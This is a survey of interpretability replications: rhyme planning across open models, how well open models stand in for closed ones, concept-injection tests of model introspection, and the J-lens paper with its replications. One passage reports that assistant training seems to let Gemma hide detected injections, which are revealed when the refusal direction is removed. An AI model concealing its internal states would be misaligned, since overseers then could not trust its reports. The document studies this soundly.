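Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, and even these two only partly match Claude. Anthropic could inject a particular word into Claude, while steering Gemma towards "light" or "night" shifted that word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in the smaller model and 50 in the larger. Both Gemma models seem better at planning a sound than a particular word.

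Ma and Rui published a direct test of scale, *Where's the Plan?* (2026), in May, four months before Jacopin's. Neither author has ties to the Anthropic study. They applied activation patching to 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters, copying activations from a poem with a different rhyme and counting how often the new line used that rhyme. The table shows results for seven of the models with all layers patched, using 100 lines per model.

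| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

The middle column is a positive control, which Jacopin's patching test lacked. Patching can redirect the rhyme in most of these models, so a general failure of the method doesn't explain the zeros in the last column. The test used only five pairs of poems, but the gap between Gemma 3 27B and the other models is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

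In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the state at the line break, and the signal was generally stronger in larger models. But patching shows that Qwen3 32B and Llama 3 70B hardly use this information from that position. A study that used only probes would have missed this and concluded that planning at the line break grows with scale in all three families.

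In Gemma 3 27B, the rhyme information moves from the rhyme word to the line break at around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this to five attention heads. Patching only the path through those heads redirected 57% of lines, compared with 63% for replacing the entire state at the best single layer. Patching random sets of heads had no effect. But even this model can plan without the line break. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to it, Gemma still planned fairly well using the rhyme word. It also planned fairly well using the line break when they blocked attention to the rhyme word.

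Size alone can't explain Jacopin's null result. Llama 3 70B is about eight times as large as Gemma 2 9B, yet only the smaller model shows a strong effect at the line break. Gemma 3 12B is also larger than Gemma 2 9B and shows no effect. Scale may still matter within a family, as the jump between Gemma 3 12B and 27B suggests. Training as an assistant is unlikely to be the cause, because the base versions of both Gemma models that show the effect also respond to steering at the line break. Gemma's tokenizer keeps the comma and the line break separate, whereas Qwen's and Llama's merge them, but the smaller Gemma 3 models also keep them separate and show no effect. Ma and Rui do not settle on a cause.

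Comparisons with Claude are even harder because Anthropic has not published Claude 3.5 Haiku's size. Jacopin's statement that it is 100 to 1,000 times larger than the models tested is an estimate.

### When an open model can stand in for a closed one

The poetry studies disagree partly because they look for different kinds of similarity. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, separates five ways in which mechanisms in two models might correspond:

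- functional: they do the same job
- developmental: they appear at the same stage of training
- positional: they sit at a similar place in the network, such as the middle layers
- relational: they connect to other components in the same way
- configurational: they occupy similar regions of the space of weights or activations

Trott tested two of these on a 2022 Mac laptop, looking for attention heads that attend to the previous token in small Pythia models that differed only in size and random seed. The heads appeared after roughly 2 billion training tokens in every model, but their layer varied, even between models of the same size. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output. If a component can end up in different layers in models trained on the same data, a replication shouldn't count as failed just because the component is in a different layer.

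Trott argues that only functional correspondence is strictly necessary for two circuits to count as doing the same thing. For rhymes, a lot depends on how the function is defined. If it is "carry the rhyme from the first line to the end of the second", nearly all of the competent models qualify. If the words in between must also lead towards the rhyme, the evidence is mixed. The route through the line break, which is a relational property, mostly fails to transfer. Maar and colleagues' claim that planning is universal and Jacopin's finding of no plan at the line break can therefore both be correct.

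Finding the rhyme at the rhyme word is unsurprising, since the model reads it there. A state at the line break that controls the ending is better evidence that the model has prepared something for the next line. Without that part of the result, the case for planning is weaker, even if the models still rhyme.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tried to measure how well one model can explain another. The team, at Meta, compared eleven open and closed models, mainly on yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question they computed

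ℓ = log P(yes) − log P(no) = z · (u_yes − u_no)

where z is the model's final internal state and the u's are unembedding vectors. The first form needs only two probabilities, which some closed models reveal. The second shows that their difference measures the internal state along one direction.

They then deleted one sentence or word at a time and recorded how much ℓ changed, which indicates how much the answer depended on the deleted text. Across all pairs of models, one model's ℓ typically explained 72% of the variation in another's. The figure was only 45% for the effects of deleting a sentence and 17% for deleting a word, so two models can give similar answers for different reasons.

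Part of that gap arises because models that answer correctly agree on which questions deserve a "yes", which raises agreement on ℓ. When Chlenski and colleagues separated the questions by correct answer, agreement on ℓ fell to 50% for "yes" questions and 41% for "no" questions, while agreement on deletions stayed at about 43% for both. It is therefore safer to conclude that agreement on answers is a poor guide to agreement on reasons than that it is always higher.

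The open models' attention patterns explained almost none of the effects of deleting sentences. The patterns were very similar across models, with one model's pattern typically explaining 90% of the variation in another's. An outsider who saw this similarity could easily assume that the models also reach their answers in the same way.

An open model can still be a good substitute in particular cases. Qwen 2.5 14B was the best open stand-in for GPT-4o. On the third of questions where Qwen's answer depended most clearly on one sentence, it identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question and 29% for chance. On the remaining questions, Qwen was right only 47% of the time, so how clearly its answer depended on one sentence gave some indication of when to trust it.

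Chlenski and colleagues recommend testing a substitute model on the same kind of claim that is being transferred. Their own tests concern which parts of a text matter, so those tests would not validate a claim about a circuit. A substitute for studying rhyme should at least be able to write rhymes. Jacopin's base models could do so only after being given example lines, which limits what can be inferred about Claude from their null results.

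The Meta study left out Claude because its word probabilities aren't public, so nobody outside Anthropic can use the study's method to check whether Gemma 3 27B is a better substitute for Claude than Llama 3 70B. But one of the tests by Maar and colleagues needs only text. An outsider could have a closed model write couplets, remove the first line and the last word of each, and see how often the model restores the rhyme. This would show whether the model's lines lead towards their endings as much as Gemma's do, though not where in the model the plan is.

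## Model introspection: one claim tested by many small teams

In 2025, Anthropic published evidence that Claude can sometimes report a change that researchers have made to its activations. The experiment needs little more than a steering vector and a question, so outsiders soon tried it on open models. Most saw the same basic effect, but they disagree about whether it amounts to introspection, meaning that the model has some access to its own internal state.

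### The experiment on Claude

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released in October 2025) used concept injection. To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded Claude's activations on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. In the test prompt, Lindsey told Claude that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey began adding the vector to Claude's activations just before the question and continued while Claude answered.

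A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, gave a yes before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. Another Claude model judged the answers. With 50 concepts, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and Opus 4 did about as well. In 100 trials without an injection, the commercial Claude models gave no false alarms.

Lindsey calls a model's report about its own state introspective if it meets four criteria. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes (grounding). The model must not have inferred it from its own earlier output (internality). The model must also represent the fact about its state before putting it into words, rather than turning an impulse to say "bread" straight into the word "bread" (metacognitive representation). Injection helps establish grounding because the researchers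 change the state themselves. The experiments offer only indirect evidence for the last criterion, as Lindsey says.

Most of that indirect evidence comes from Claude saying yes. Steering with "bread" makes that word more likely, so naming it is unsurprising, but a bread vector has no obvious connection with the idea of having been altered. Lindsey also injected the vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and Claude did not say yes more often. Random vectors worked less often, in 9 of 100 trials even at a much higher strength. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals, though the words Claude named followed no pattern. That was an early hint that detection might not depend on what the vector means.

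### Asking after the steering has stopped

Lindsey left the steering on while Claude answered, so it is hard to tell whether Claude identified the concept or was pushed to say it. Theia Vogel, writing as vgel, avoided this problem in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (2025), which tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. Vogel steered the model only while it processed the first message and a fixed, nearly empty reply, then switched the steering off before asking the question. Any effect on the answer had to come through what the model had stored from that earlier text, since a transformer saves some of what its attention layers compute and reuses it for later tokens.

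Vogel then measured the probability of "yes", which reveals shifts too small to show up in ordinary answers. A "cat" injection raised it from 0.15% to 0.52%. When Vogel added an explanation of how a transformer could access its earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the injection raised the probability from 0.76% to 53%. With filler text of the same length, the probability reached only 4%, so the length of the prompt explains little of the gain. When the prompt gave the wrong location for the injection, the probability was 22%.

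In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) extended the test to nine concepts. When a concept was injected, adding the explanation to the prompt raised the average probability of "yes" from 0.3% to 39.9%. Without injection, it rose only from 0.2% to 0.8%. They also had the model choose the injected concept from a shuffled, numbered list. With the best of 24 prompts, it chose "programming" almost every time and "death" and "truth" more than 85% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". In the blog post, "cat" had produced a stronger "yes" than "bread", so being easy to detect doesn't seem to make a concept easy to identify.

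The effect depends heavily on wording. The explanation that helped Qwen reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen's best accuracy, 84%, came from asking whether any concept seemed "particularly salient" after a passage of meaningless filler. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that a model could answer that question from the concept's direct effect, without representing that anyone had altered it. *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, by the same team, says the nine concepts were chosen partly for how well the model detected them, so the 39.9% may be high for concepts in general.

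### A general push towards "yes"

Steering might also make a model more likely to say yes to anything. Victor Godet tested this in *Introspection or confusion?* (2025) by asking Mistral 22B whether it detected an injected thought and, as a control, whether it believed that 1 + 1 = 3. Godet measured ℓ, the difference between log P(yes) and log P(no), which Chlenski and colleagues used to compare models. As the steering grew stronger, ℓ rose similarly for both questions, until the model said yes to both.

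Counting "yes" answers can hide such a shift. Suppose ℓ starts at −4 for the injection question and −10 for the arithmetic, and steering adds 5 to each. The values become +1 and −5, so the first answer changes to yes and the second stays no, even though steering raised ℓ equally for both. Lindsey's control counted answers, so it cannot rule out an equal shift in Claude.

Vogel's control has a similar weakness. With the long explanatory prompt, steering raised the average probability of "yes" to obviously false questions from 0.001% to 0.005%. That is a fivefold increase, or a rise in ℓ of about 1.6, although the published figures are rounded and the true rise could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.4. With the same prompt, the "cat" injection raised ℓ for the injection question by about 5.0, which is about three times the rise for the control questions. The percentages make the difference look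 like a factor of thousands.

Godet's test was also limited, since most of it used one vector, for text in capital letters, and a very short prompt. A commenter on the post repeated it on Gemma 2 models with concept vectors like Lindsey's. The results for the two questions differed clearly with the "sandwich" vector but hardly at all with the "water" vector.

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, ran a more systematic version on Llama 3.1 8B. After they corrected for the model's usual preference for "no", the model appeared to detect injections with up to 97% accuracy. But across 40 combinations of layer and strength, ℓ shifted almost identically for factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater (r = 0.999). In the strongest case, ℓ rose by 3.19 for the injection question and 3.22 for the factual ones. For the injection question ℓ had started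 at −3.96, so even after the rise the model would, on average, still have said "no". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) finds the same bias in this model but notes that it may not arise in models as large as Claude Opus 4.

Hahami and colleagues then set two tasks that a general bias towards answering "yes" can't solve. The model identified which of ten sentences had received the injection with up to 88% accuracy (chance is 10%), and which of two injections was stronger with up to 83% accuracy (chance is 50%). They call this partial introspection. However, the model succeeded only when the injection was in the early layers. These come so soon after the word embeddings that injecting there is rather like changing the text, so the model may just be picking the sentence that reads strangely.

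Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, tested a version of that explanation. Their prompts contain ten candidate words, and the model must say which position received an injection, or "none". Averaged over six ways of labelling the positions, the results were:

| Model | Right position, with injection | "None", without injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
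| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

When Zou and colleagues wrote the concept's own word into the text instead of injecting the concept, accuracy stayed low. Random vectors of the same size gave results below chance. So neither an out-of-place word nor the size of the disturbance explains the result. But the scores are probably higher than they would be for an arbitrary concept, because the team kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials.

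### Detecting something without knowing what

The largest replication is *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), by a philosopher and a linguist at the University of Texas. It tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 more. The study is independent but not low-compute, since the Llama model alone takes up about 810 GB in 16-bit format. Steering stayed on while the models answered, as in Lindsey's experiment. The rates below cover only coherent answers and are averaged over several steering strengths.

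| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest detection rate | 53.9% (layer 30) | 31.7% (layer 30) |
| Lowest detection rate | 3.6% (layer 80) | 4.3% (layer 70) |
| Highest identification rate | 13.9% (layer 70) | 12.9% (layer 30) |
| Lowest identification rate | 1.3% (layer 80) | 0.7% (layer 80) |
| False alarms without steering | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

Claude's 20% required a correct name, so the comparable figures here are the identification rates, not the 53.9%. (Another attempt on the same Llama model had no successes in 400 trials.)

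Lederman and Mahowald found little general bias toward saying yes on plain questions. Steered Qwen almost never said that Australia is larger than Asia or claimed to be human. But it was much more willing to say yes when they presented a false claim in the same way as the injection question. For example, they told it that on half of the trials a researcher would give it the sensation of having hands. At layer 30 and the highest strength, it reported feeling hands 29% of the time. When they asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, it said yes 16% of the time, though it always said no without steering. At many layers, it was also about as likely to report an injection in another model, whose state it had no way of knowing, as in itself.

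At layer 30 and some others, the model answered "yes" to these questions less often than to the injection question, and Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the effect there is genuine. This comparison uses counts of "yes" answers, so Godet's objection applies. They also used the logit lens on trials where the model denied an injection. In the middle layers, steering had made "yes" far more likely relative to "no", whereas on the plain factual questions it mostly made "yes" less likely. This is better evidence of an effect specific to the injection question, although the paper gives the size of the rise as 10 to 1,000 times in one place and at least a million times in another.

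The most striking result was how often the models' wrong answers were "apple". Of the 4,733 times Qwen named a specific wrong concept, 3,542 (74.8%) were "apple", followed by "dog" at 6%. Qwen may be falling back on a default, since it outputs "apple" with 97% probability when asked simply to name a word. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%, but Llama has no such default, and Lederman and Mahowald can't explain the result. Lindsey had seen a hint of this in a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals, whose false alarms most often named "apple" and "elephant".

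The model often reports an injection but names a common, concrete object unrelated to the injected concept. If it detected injections by reading the concept, it should usually be able to name the concept or come close. Lederman and Mahowald therefore propose that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects that something is unusual without identifying what it is. On this view, it sometimes names the right concept because steering makes that word more likely.

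The evidence from near-misses is weaker than it appears. Lederman and Mahowald told the grading model to be very lenient and to accept anything "in the same semantic neighborhood", so "weather" counted as correct for "lightning". Most close guesses were therefore marked correct, so it's no surprise that the wrong ones were unrelated. The low identification rates and the dominance of "apple" don't depend on the lenient grading.

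Two further experiments separated detection from naming. In the first, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's opening "Ok." with the injected concept, such as "Bread." This raised Qwen's identification rate by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by at most 11.4, with still no false alarms. In the second, they switched off steering before Qwen answered. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when it was injected at layer 50 or above. The drop was not significant at layers 20 to 40, where detection was strongest. Steering during the answer can't explain correct names at those layers, so some information about the concept must have remained from the prompt. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' list test supports this conclusion. Lederman and Mahowald reply that such information can influence an answer without the model recognising it as an injected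 thought.

### A default "no" that an injection switches off

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. Lindsey and Ameisen advised on and co-authored the paper, so it is not independent. Across 500 concepts, the model detected about 39% of injections at the chosen setting, with no false alarms.

Macar and colleagues describe a circuit with two stages. "Gate" features late in the network push the model to answer no, and are most active when nothing has been injected. An injection activates earlier features, called "evidence carriers", which suppress the gates. When they reset 200 gates to their uninjected values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injected runs into uninjected ones made the model report an injection up to 25% of the time. There are hundreds of thousands of evidence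 carriers, and no small group of them has much effect. Naming the concept relies mostly on other, later parts of the network, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's separation of the two abilities.

Training a model as an assistant seems to create the ability to detect an injection and also to hide it. The base version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published several stages of training, began to tell the two cases apart only after a stage that contrasts preferred answers with rejected ones. But when Macar and colleagues removed from Gemma the direction associated with refusing requests, detection at a lower steering strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

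They also tested whether injected vectors trigger detection merely by pointing partly along a single "yes" direction. If so, a vector and its exact opposite could not both trigger detection. They took pairs of easily detected concepts and steered with the difference between the two concepts' vectors, in both directions. Both directions triggered detection in 23% of pairs.

This is evidence against a single "yes" direction, but not against a general weakening of "no". The gates behave much as they would if "no" were weakened, since injections in either direction turn them down and many respond to the wording of negative answers in general. If resetting the same gates also made "yes" less likely on steered questions like "Is the Earth flat?", the circuit would be a mechanism for the bias Godet described. If resetting them affected only the injection question, the case for something like self-monitoring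 would be much stronger.

Macar and colleagues had found that no single attention head or layer mattered much. In smaller models, Zou and colleagues found sets of 32 attention heads that influence whether the model reports any injection, and one or two heads in a later layer that help select the position. Both findings can be right, because 32 heads may matter together when none does alone, and a model that has to say where an injection is must also move information from that position to its answer.

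### The entropy account and what it leaves out

A post called *Introspection or entropy?* develops Godet's objection into a fuller explanation. It proposes that steering makes a model less certain of any yes-or-no answer, so that

ℓ(after) ≈ k × ℓ(before), with k between 0 and 1

The model's answer shifts from a confident "no" to an uncertain one, and sometimes to "yes." The steering vector is still active, so the model then names the concept. Neither step requires the model to represent its own state.

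The post's main evidence is a logit test on 14 open models. The test measures how much an injection raises ℓ on the injection question, then subtracts the rise on factual questions. The average difference was 0.013, with a 95% interval from −0.138 to 0.163. But the difference varied widely between models. It was +4.14 for Qwen 1.7B, +3.27 for a small Llama model, and about −2.8 for both OLMo 7B and Qwen 32B. Because of the spread in those four values, a 95% interval computed with the 14 models as the sample would be at least ±1. The average near zero therefore doesn't show that models lack the effect, and the post describes the results as mixed.

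A second test used questions whose correct answer is "yes". If steering reduces certainty, it should push the answer to "Is the Earth round?" towards "no". It did so in several models, including Qwen3-235B, but had the opposite effect in Gemma 1B and Mistral 123B. The pattern was clearer across individual questions, where the most confident answers moved furthest towards zero.

In a third test, the question named either the injected concept or an unrelated one. Injecting "masquerades" while asking about "oceans" raised ℓ about as much as injecting "oceans" did. The post presents this as evidence against introspection, but content-agnostic detection would produce the same result.

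Compression alone should not raise detection above about 50%, because moving ℓ towards zero can never make "yes" more likely than "no". Macar and colleagues report 97% for the concept "Trees" in Gemma 3 27B, so something else must contribute to that result, even if it is only a push towards "yes" specific to that vector. In a reply, the *Latent Introspection* team adds that leaving the steering on during the answer creates much of the noise, and that their own design rules out the post's explanation of naming.

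Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise a different objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, which is that the models that respond to the injection may be detecting just an unusual situation rather than a change to their activations. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had passed the ordinary test, often reported injections in these trials too.

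That mistake is understandable, because the only other answer available was that nothing had happened. So Singh and colleagues added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text. With three options, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection if the report depends on an internal change and isn't a direct translation of it. The two groups disagree partly about what "introspection" means, since Singh and colleagues require the model to represent its own states as such, which neither group claims to have shown.

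The table compares a general bias, whether towards "yes" or towards uncertainty, with content-agnostic detection.

| Finding | General bias | Content-agnostic detection |
|---|---|---|
| In Llama 3.1 8B, unrelated questions shift just as much | Predicts it | Must assume that small models lack the ability or can't express it in a yes-or-no answer |
| It makes no difference which concept the question names | Predicts it | Predicts it |
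| Models can locate an injection among ten positions | Leaves it unexplained | Fits, if the model also registers where the anomaly is |
| Steered Qwen reports having hands | Fits, if the bias depends on how the question is framed | Leaves it unexplained |
| Qwen picks some concepts from a list after steering stops | Leaves it unexplained | Needs a lasting trace of the concept that detection doesn't use |

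These results don't settle what happens in Claude, which outsiders can't test directly, as Singh and colleagues note. Anthropic could measure ℓ in Claude Opus 4.1, with and without an injection, for the original question and for similarly framed false claims, such as the one about hands. It could also turn the injection off before asking. If ℓ rose equally for all the questions, the "yes" would be no evidence of introspection. A clearly larger rise for the original question would rule out a uniform push toward "yes", and comparing questions with similar starting values of ℓ would also test the entropy account.

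## The J-lens: a replication published with the paper and a failed one after it

Anthropic's J-lens paper came out in July 2026 together with an outside test on an open model. In September, a LessWrong post reported that the lens had failed on GPT-2. The two tests measured different things, so they conflict less than they seem to.

### From a layer's state to a list of words

The logit lens reads a middle layer as though it were the last. This works badly if later layers move information around before the output, so the J-lens first estimates what those layers do on average. If one number in the residual stream changes slightly at layer ℓ and position t, the numbers in the final layer change too, both at that position and at later ones. The table of all these rates of change is called a Jacobian. The J-lens averages it over many prompts, over positions t, and over every position t′ from t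 onwards:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

To read a particular state h, it multiplies h by this average, normalises the result as the model does before its own output, and applies the unembedding matrix W:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h))

The softmax turns scores into probabilities. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

Suppose a state has only two numbers, (a, b), and the output reads the word "spider" from b alone. The middle layers store "spider" in a, and later layers on average add 2a to b. For the state (1, 0), the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0. The J-lens first turns (1, 0) into (1, 2), so it gives "spider" a score of 2 (ignoring the normalisation).

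### What Anthropic claimed

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used the lens mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lens assigns each word in the vocabulary a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to output that word now or later. They call the set of states made up of a few such directions, usually at most 25, the "J-space". The J-space accounted for no more than 10% of the variance in Claude's activations.

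Their main claim is that this small part works like a "global workspace", a term from neuroscience for a limited store of information that many brain processes can use at once. They report that Claude can describe what is in the J-space, uses it for multi-step reasoning and doesn't need it for routine tasks such as continuing a text.

Most of the causal evidence comes from swaps, which exchange the amounts of two words' directions in the model's state and leave the rest alone. For example, Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its answer to "6". Across 50 such prompts, swapping the unspoken step produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

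The "spider" direction might contain some of the direction for "8". To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that Claude uses that step before it has computed the answer.

They make a more modest claim about the J-lens itself. They write that the logit lens captures much of the same structure but somewhat less reliably, especially in earlier layers.

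### The commissioned test on Qwen

Anthropic asked several outside experts to comment on the paper, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) calls the paper "fantastic" and accepts that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate steps and that the J-lens reads this memory better than the logit lens does. He is "somewhat persuaded" that the J-lens is useful in practice and takes no strong position on the comparison with the brain.

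For an experiment in the review, Nanda and two scholars in the MATS research programme, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, worked from an advance draft of the paper and fitted a lens to Qwen 3.6 27B. They used 25 prompts of 128 tokens each, compared with 1,000 prompts in the original, because the paper's tests showed that 10 worked almost as well. They also built new test sets suited to Qwen's abilities.

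| Test | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Multilingual concepts, read and swapped | Replicated |
| Typos | Replicated |
| Verbal report, after swapping what the model has in mind | Weak positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Grouping of layers into bands | Similar bands, less distinct |
| Word association | Low scores, but counted as replicated |
| Multi-hop facts | Swapping the intermediate step had a weak effect, and swapping the answer did better |
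| Poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

The multi-hop result matters most. Nanda describes a shortcut that could imitate two-step reasoning. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might get a general "Frenchness" from "champagne", add a direction for "capital city", and arrive at "Paris" without using "France" as a separate step. If so, swapping "France" would still change the answer, because "France" and "Paris" share the "Frenchness", but swapping "Paris" should work at least as well.

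On Claude, swapping the intermediate step worked better than swapping the answer in the layers between the two steps, which is evidence against the shortcut. On Qwen, swapping the answer worked better throughout, as we would expect if the model used the shortcut. Nanda suspects that the facts Qwen could handle were too easy and included closely related pairs like France and Paris. That is plausible, but without testing harder facts, we can't tell from the Qwen result whether the model used two-step reasoning or the shortcut.

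Nanda says experimenter error or a weaker model may explain the poetry and arithmetic failures. The poetry failure may also have a more specific cause. In Ma and Rui's rhyme experiments, Qwen3 32B hardly used the state at the line break to choose its rhyme, whereas the planned rhyme that Gurnee and colleagues swapped in Claude was visible at the start of the second line. If Qwen 3.6 resembles its predecessor, a failure on poetry would be expected.

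The paper shows 21 and then 42 appearing in Claude as it computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 = 49. Goltsev (2026), in *The Model's Inner Stage*, points out that Qwen2.5 splits numbers into single digits, so its vocabulary has no token for "21" or "42" and the J-lens has no direction for either. If Qwen 3.6 does the same, the lens could miss 21 and 42 even if the model computes them.

Nanda says the experiment replicated "the core claims". Anthropic's introduction to the commentaries more accurately calls it a replication of "some of our findings". The experiment shows that the lens can read concepts in a second model family and that changing some of them affects the output. But the review counts multi-hop recall, poetry and arithmetic among the paper's most convincing evidence, and none of these clearly replicated. The list also doesn't include a test of whether the model can do routine tasks without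 the J-space.

The word-association result also left a lot of room for judgement. Nanda counts it as a success because the test set allowed only one correct answer, and the team found by inspection that other relevant words ranked much higher. This may be right, but someone who doubted the paper could have called the same scores a failure.

The team also made a new finding, that the lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" on ambiguous sentences. Qwen initially recognised the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but when the team steered it away from these tokens, it answered with nutritional advice. Nanda calls the finding preliminary and says the team picked the examples by hand.

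### What advance access gains and costs

The team had the draft early, so its results on an open model came out the same day as the paper, which studied a closed one. Nanda found the implementation details and suggested checks in the draft's appendices very helpful. The team also tried the method on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, which took about an hour with four prompts on eight H200s (data-centre graphics cards).

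None of the three wrote the paper or worked for Anthropic at the time, so their test counts as independent, although Nanda had once been on Anthropic's interpretability team. Anthropic also chose whom to ask, and it picked someone who acknowledges having already suspected that such a working memory existed. The team had limited time before publication, and Nanda says they hadn't refined their test sets much, which makes the failures harder to interpret.

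A laboratory could keep the benefits of early access and reduce these drawbacks by also inviting a known sceptic, promising to publish every result, and asking each team to choose its tests and pass marks before fitting a lens. The word-association scores would then have counted as a success or a failure before anyone looked at individual examples.

### The failure on GPT-2

The September post came from the self-described beginner who had rewritten the lens to run on an Intel Mac. The writer ran 60 new prompts through GPT-2 and recorded how highly each lens ranked the model's top output token at each layer. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. The writer credited the J-lens with the remaining layer but reported its rank there as 221, against 220 for the logit lens, so the logit lens may have done slightly better there too.

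In the small model, the J-lens's median rank for the right token was in the thousands in early layers, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. A second test used the next five tokens of the text, where the J-lens should have an advantage because it averages over later positions. It still did worse than the logit lens by 8 to 9 nats, which means it gave the actual tokens a probability roughly 3,000 to 8,000 times lower.

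The writer then looked for ways in which the result could be wrong:

- Fitting on 150 texts instead of 30 changed little.
- Both lenses share a term that favours common tokens. Subtracting it changed the ranks a great deal but not which lens won.
- Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in J made the J-lens win at 7 of 11 layers.
- Leaving more of each text's opening positions out of the fit improved the J-lens's early-layer ranks about twentyfold, but it still lost everywhere.
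- Moving to GPT-2 medium did not help.

The writer was right not to accept the win at 7 layers. The thinned-out lens had only nine different top guesses across all 60 prompts, and they were filler such as commas and spaces. Because the next token is often a common one, a lens that always guesses common tokens can get a good rank whatever its input. The surviving entries came mostly from two of GPT-2's "outlier dimensions", numbers in the residual stream that are very large whatever the text.

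The result on scale is less convincing. According to the post, the gap on future tokens widened in the larger model, but at every distance it was smaller in GPT-2 medium than in GPT-2 small. Within GPT-2 medium, the gap did grow with distance, from 5.0 nats for the next token to 7.3 for the fifth.

Two of the stress tests also point to a problem with the fit. After the writer removed the term for common tokens, the J-lens ranked the correct token 40,992nd at the first layer. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so a random ordering would rank it about 25,000th on average. A lens that only lacked information would rank it near there, so this one was actively lowering the correct token's rank.

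The other clue is the effect of leaving out opening positions, where activations are often unusually large. The average rank in early layers fell from 8,320 with none left out to 1,937 with 16 left out and 408 with 32, and it was still falling quickly when the test stopped. The writer had checked that the code computed derivatives correctly, but averaging correct derivatives can still give a poor result if a few extreme positions dominate.

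### Why the measure decides the winner

Even a perfectly fitted lens might have lost the main GPT-2 test, because that test scores a lens on whether it shows the model's next token. A lens that shows "spider" halfway through the question about legs has found the intermediate step, but it scores poorly for not showing "8". Gurnee and colleagues criticise an earlier method, the tuned lens, for skipping ahead to the output instead of showing such steps.

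Looking only at the next token also removes much of the J-lens's advantage. Nanda gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", where a model retrieves "basketball" at "Jordan", several words before it can use it. According to Nanda, the paper's own tests show that versions of the lens restricted to a single position only mildly outperform the logit lens, and that most of the gain comes from including later positions.

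Goltsev's fits to two Qwen2.5 models show that the choice of measure can change which lens looks better on the same model. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the logit lens agreed with the final next token more often in the middle layers than the J-lens did. Goltsev expected this, since the J-lens isn't meant to predict that token. But when Goltsev asked the same model for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the J-lens gave "Paris" a probability of 0.25 and "France" 0.12 at layer 9. The logit lens showed nothing useful until layer 22 and never gave "France" more than 0.009.

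| Measure | Model | Better lens |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of the next token | GPT-2 small | Logit lens, at all 11 layers |
| Agreement with the next token, middle layers | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Logit lens |
| Agreement with the next token, layer 20 | Qwen2.5 7B | J-lens, 0.10 to 0.03 |
| Showing "France" before the answer | Qwen2.5 1.5B | J-lens |

The Eiffel Tower prompt is a good test of what a lens can read, but it doesn't test multi-step reasoning well because a model could go straight from the tower to Paris without needing France. Goltsev's 1.5-billion-parameter model couldn't answer the spider question, and "spider" never ranked above 17,794th.

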